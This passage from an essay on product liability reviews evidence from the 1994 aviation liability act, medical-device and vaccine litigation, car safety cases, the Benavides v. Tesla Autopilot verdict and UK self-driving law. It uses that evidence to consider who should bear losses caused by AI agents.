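The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats when the regulator certified them and weren't flying scheduled passenger services. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. People who weren't on board can still sue, as can anyone who proves that the manufacturer hid relevant information from the aviation regulator. The Act therefore works much like a disclaimer, because it affects the rights of people in PocketOS's position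 but not those of strangers.

When liability shifts, makers and users usually both change their behavior, so the two effects are hard to separate. Because the makers in this case had designed the planes decades earlier, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, could isolate how pilots and owners responded.

An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), describes the method in detail. It follows a sample of 20,000 American planes from 1982 to 2003. About 65 per cent of small planes were already past the 18-year cut-off when the Act took effect, and others reached it later.

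| Comparison | Change in a plane's yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger planes, before and after 1994 | 11.2 per cent lower |
| Planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003 | 11.6 per cent lower |
| Planes aged 19 against planes aged 17 | About 15 per cent lower, but possibly chance |
| An imaginary version of the Act in 1987 | No fall |

The first two results almost match even though they come from different sources of variation, so a coincidence is unlikely. The published estimate is slightly larger, at 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

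Measuring whether pilots had become more careful was harder, because the best records of their habits come from accident reports, and pilots who crash may be less careful than most. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather. Among these, the Act raised by 14.5 per cent the chance that a plane had been inspected in the past year. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Night flying fell by about two-thirds, although that estimate uses only two years of data from after the Act.

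Much of the improvement came from pilots flying less or at safer times, as Shavell's power mower example would predict. But a pilot who gives up a night flight loses the value of that flight, so the fall in accidents overstates the net benefit.

It is also unclear how many lives the Act saved. The 2008 version suggests 58 a year, but that figure assumes deaths fell in proportion to accidents, and the same version found no fall in accidents that badly damaged or destroyed a plane. The published version did find fewer major accidents of the kind pilots can control.

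This shows how much more care users take when they bear the loss, which the studies of people checking AI couldn't measure. The 13.6 per cent fall happens to match the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. In the worked example, at that rate and with λ at zero, user liability cost about twice as much as developer liability.

Users of AI agents might respond more strongly than pilots did. A pilot already has a strong reason not to crash, so losing possible compensation adds little, whereas a refund removes most of the reason to check an agent's payments. But pilots also have licences, compulsory training and plenty of safety information. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers of other products would become more careful in the same way.

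The study can't show how the Act affected new designs, which is the more important question for AI agents. A developer can change its agent every month, so shifting the loss to users would affect the agent's next version as well as users' habits.

Even for new planes, the Act tests only a fairly small cut in liability. Suppose a plane lasts 40 years and its maker expects the same liability in each of them. At 5 per cent interest, the liability the Act removes, from after year 18, makes up about a third of the total value at the time the plane is designed. The maker's share of the loss therefore falls from 1 to about 0.68. At that share, the developer in the worked example would still keep the undo feature. A $240 cap on a $50,000 loss would reduce the share much further, to about 0.005.

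### Fewer planes, and older ones

Congress passed the Act because the industry was collapsing. Annual sales of small aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech had stopped making most of their small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Manufacturers could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) argues that holding manufacturers strictly liable made flying more dangerous. It attributes a 90 per cent fall in aircraft sales to the growth in manufacturers' liability costs between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept their old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

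Liability probably wasn't the only cause of the collapse. In an article, the political scientist Truitt and a co-author also consider interest rates, which matter a great deal to people who borrow to buy planes. Production recovered and Cessna returned to the market after the Act, but the wider economy was also improving. The 90 per cent figure therefore looks more like an upper limit on liability's effect than a measurement of it.

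Home-built planes suggest that if liability made hosted AI agents much more expensive, some people would instead run a downloaded model with agent software such as OpenClaw. Nobody could then replace a faulty version for every user. But most of the liability burden on aircraft manufacturers came from old planes they couldn't recall cheaply, whereas a developer that hosts its agent can retire an old version in a day.

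Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, although their members would lose the right to sue. This is good evidence that informed customers sometimes prefer a cheaper product to a right to compensation. It supports letting a bank negotiate away some of its rights, but it is weak evidence of what subscribers who never read the terms would prefer.

### New products and safer products

Manufacturers often warn that liability stops them from inventing things. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that it did so only at very high levels. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs did more research on new products. At the average level, liability raised research spending, relative to company size, by 15 per cent.

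That fits the theory, since a company that pays for accidents gains from inventing ways to prevent them. But the study compares large American manufacturers in the 1980s, and companies with complicated, risky products may both spend more on research and face more claims. It also measures only how much research companies did and doesn't show whether customers had fewer injuries.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, come closer to separating the two. They followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits, a company was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind in dispute. The drop was about half as large for rivals making the same kind of device. Applications in other product lines didn't fall, and applications for the disputed kind recovered from around the second year after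 the lawsuits ended.

Those lawsuits lasted seven years on average, so the delay harms patients waiting for a better device. Companies seem to delay partly because they fear that a redesign will help prove the old device was defective. The same fear could be especially harmful for AI agents, which developers ought to fix within days. Courts could reduce it by refusing to treat a new safeguard as evidence against the version that lacked it.

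The devices that companies did introduce during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. Reports of deaths and injuries fell, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. During the lawsuits, a larger share of the patents companies filed mentioned safety or faults. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so some of the fall in reported injuries could be because doctors used the devices less. Patent counts don't depend on use, but a patent is only a plan for a safer device. Together, the two measures are decent evidence that liability delayed new products but made them safer.

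The same study tested whether making problems public affects lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US medical regulator let makers of some devices file summary reports of problems, and it kept 5.8 million of these reports out of its public database. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. If AI developers can keep their agents' accidents private, a strict liability rule may lead to few claims.

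*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a case where liability did far more damage. According to an earlier version of the paper (Galasso and Luo, 2019), it began when Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. A maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its suppliers faced lawsuits too. Large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for implants of any kind.

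Patents for other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints, fell by 36 per cent compared with patents for other medical devices. Patents for the plastics didn't fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. For example, a supplier that earns $1 million a year from implant makers and expects $5 million a year in legal costs could try to charge them $4 million more. But it would be easier to leave the market, because small customers may not be able to afford the increase and nobody can be sure that $5 million is the right figure.

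In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

This is a serious warning for proposals that let a victim collect full compensation from the developer of the original model. A developer that earns a few thousand dollars from a medical start-up could decide that the start-up isn't worth the risk. But the comparison has an important limit, because DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and didn't design the implant, whereas a model's developer trains the behaviour that may later cause the harm. Under the 1998 exemption, a company with that much control over the final product would probably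 have remained liable.

Medicines show two other ways in which liability can go wrong. Several vaccine makers left the market in the 1970s and 1980s, probably because they earned little from each dose compared with what a lawsuit could cost. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The fund helps victims, but a company pays the same tax even if its vaccine is safer than others for the same disease. That is tolerable because a regulator examines every vaccine before anyone can sell it. A similar fund for AI agents would need either such a regulator or contributions that depended on each agent's safety record.

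The other problem arises when one state acts alone. Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper discusses work by Helland and colleagues on drug companies, which tend to charge one price across the country. If a small state makes these companies more liable, the national price hardly changes. But patients and doctors in that state bear less of the risk, so sales there may rise. A single state's strict liability law for AI agents could likewise encourage riskier use there without giving developers much reason to change the product.

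### Whether liability reduces injuries and deaths

Very few studies directly measure whether liability makes products safer, and several found no effect. In a 1988 study, the legal scholar George Priest compared American accident rates with the growth of product liability lawsuits and saw no sign that the lawsuits had made people safer. In 1991, John Graham of the Harvard School of Public Health found little evidence that carmakers' growing liability had been necessary for the improvements in car safety. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability rest partly on findings like these.

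These findings are weaker than they look, because accident rates were already falling and new federal safety rules arrived in the same period, which would make a moderate effect of liability hard to see.

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared American states that limited lawsuits at different times between 1981 and 2000. Overall, the limits were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents, which is awkward for supporters of liability. One explanation is that the limits made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But one type of limit was associated with more deaths, and the study covers accidents in general, many of which involve no defective product. The findings are a reason to worry that liability can do harm, but they can't settle whether it makes a particular product safer.

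Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) found that complications in childbirth rose when states capped damages for pain and suffering, but fell when states stopped making one defendant pay another's share. A doctor may be more careful if a richer hospital won't cover the bill. This is a reason not to make a model's developer pay for all the harm a careless deployer causes, although doctors generally have insurance and many AI start-ups don't.

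Studies of car insurance test whether users are more careful when they are liable. Starting in the 1970s, some American states made injured people claim from their own insurers and restricted their right to sue careless drivers. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that these laws increased road deaths, and Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found the same in 2001. Also in 2001, David Loughran of RAND, a research institute, found no effect. The evidence that liability makes users careful is therefore mixed too, and the aircraft study remains the strongest evidence for it.

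### From careless drivers to crash-resistant cars

Until the 1960s, American carmakers, courts and police mostly treated crashes as the driver's fault. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker didn't have to design its cars to protect people in collisions, because colliding wasn't part of a car's intended purpose.

Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court disagreed. A head-on crash had driven a steering column into the driver's head. The court held that crashes are foreseeable whoever causes them, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Under this rule, the carmaker pays for the extra harm caused by the poor design. Suppose a user's careless instruction to an AI agent causes a $2,000 loss, and an undo feature would have limited the loss to $500. Under the same rule, the user would bear $500 and the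 developer $1,500.

The rule gives a manufacturer a reason to make accidents less severe as well as rarer, an incentive that a liability cap removes. It doesn't depend on the user being blameless.

Cars did become much safer. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to a little over one in recent years. Liability is hard to credit for much of this. Carmakers began fitting collapsible steering columns in 1967, before the *Larsen* ruling, and federal rules required them from 1968.

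The Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, is a better candidate for a case where a lawsuit made a product safer. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars that June. But federal investigators had found a safety defect the month before, and the press had been covering the fires since 1977. The lawsuit helped to produce evidence and publicity, but it is unclear whether it would have led to the recall without the regulator. People harmed by AI agents have no comparable regulator to investigate for them.

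### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Driver-assistance systems revived the argument about who is at fault in a crash. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This puts the driver at risk of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla.

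In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026), in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury decided that a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The victims named three missing safeguards: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that these weren't standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's controls. The Chamber also warns that braking for obstacles outside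 the lane can make a car stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it.

The point about braking is reasonable. The first two safeguards are harder to dismiss, because a safeguard can be feasible well before it is standard. General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017, and American crash investigators had urged carmakers that year to limit where such systems work.

The Chamber argues more broadly that carmakers will stop adding safety features if each new one creates a duty to add more. That would be a good objection if Autopilot only made driving safer, but a system that steers for long periods also gives drivers a reason to stop watching, as the victims' lawyers argued. The objection therefore applies better to a developer that adds an approval step to its agent than to one that makes supervision seem unnecessary and then relies on users to supervise.

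Tesla's payment depends heavily on the appeal. Its 33 per cent share implies total compensation of about $129 million.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Compared with the total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243m | 1.9 times |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's compensation | $170m | 1.3 times |
| Tesla pays no punitive damages | $43m | 0.33 times |
| Tesla wins | $0 | 0 |

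Most victims never win a verdict like this one. Many earlier lawsuits over Tesla's driving systems ended without a trial, and Tesla won two before California juries in 2023. If one case in five led to a similar verdict and the rest paid nothing, Tesla's average share would be 0.38 with the punitive damages and 0.07 without them. The punitive award may therefore make the average payment large enough to affect a design, even though it looks extreme in a single case. This method is crude because no jury knows how many other victims went unpaid.

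Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Tesla made the clearest change to Autopilot before the verdict, so the verdict can't explain it. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars in the United States and updated their software to make drivers pay more attention. The federal road-safety regulator had concluded after a long investigation that the existing controls might not prevent misuse. Lawsuits were already under way, but the regulator could seek a fix for every car at once.

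### When the maker answers for the driving

Some companies have accepted responsibility in advance. Mercedes-Benz has said it will take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system causes while driving the car. The driver can look away from the road but must take over when alerted. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so Waymo is the obvious company to sue.

| System | What the person must do | Who answers for the driving |
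|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Watch the road constantly | The driver, and Tesla if a defect contributed |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Take over when asked | Mercedes, while the system is driving |
| Waymo robotaxi | Nothing | Waymo |

Drive Pilot works only on certain motorways, at limited speeds and in suitable conditions. These limits are close to the first safeguard missing from McGee's car. Waymo also restricts its cars to areas it has prepared for. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human drivers, and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars.

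These examples are encouraging but can't prove that liability made the systems safer. Companies with safe systems are more willing to accept liability, and regulators require many of the same limits. Accepting liability may also have reduced what the products could do, and a car that drives itself only in slow motorway traffic isn't worth much to most people. A developer that promised to pay for its agent's mistakes would probably start by limiting the agent to a similarly short list of tasks.

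Britain has written this division of responsibility into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for dangerous driving while the system is in control, but must respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act also restricts marketing that could suggest an ordinary driver-assistance system is self-driving. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

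Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was faulty. If the owner failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's own injuries. Other victims still receive compensation, and the insurer may reclaim some of that money from the owner.

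This arrangement would suit agents in some ways. Strangers would get paid quickly, insurers would have the money and expertise to pursue developers, and users would keep a clear duty that they could perform. But it depends on every car having a registered owner and compulsory insurance. An agent that cancels a stranger's gym booking has no registration or insurer, so the stranger would first have to find out whose agent it was.
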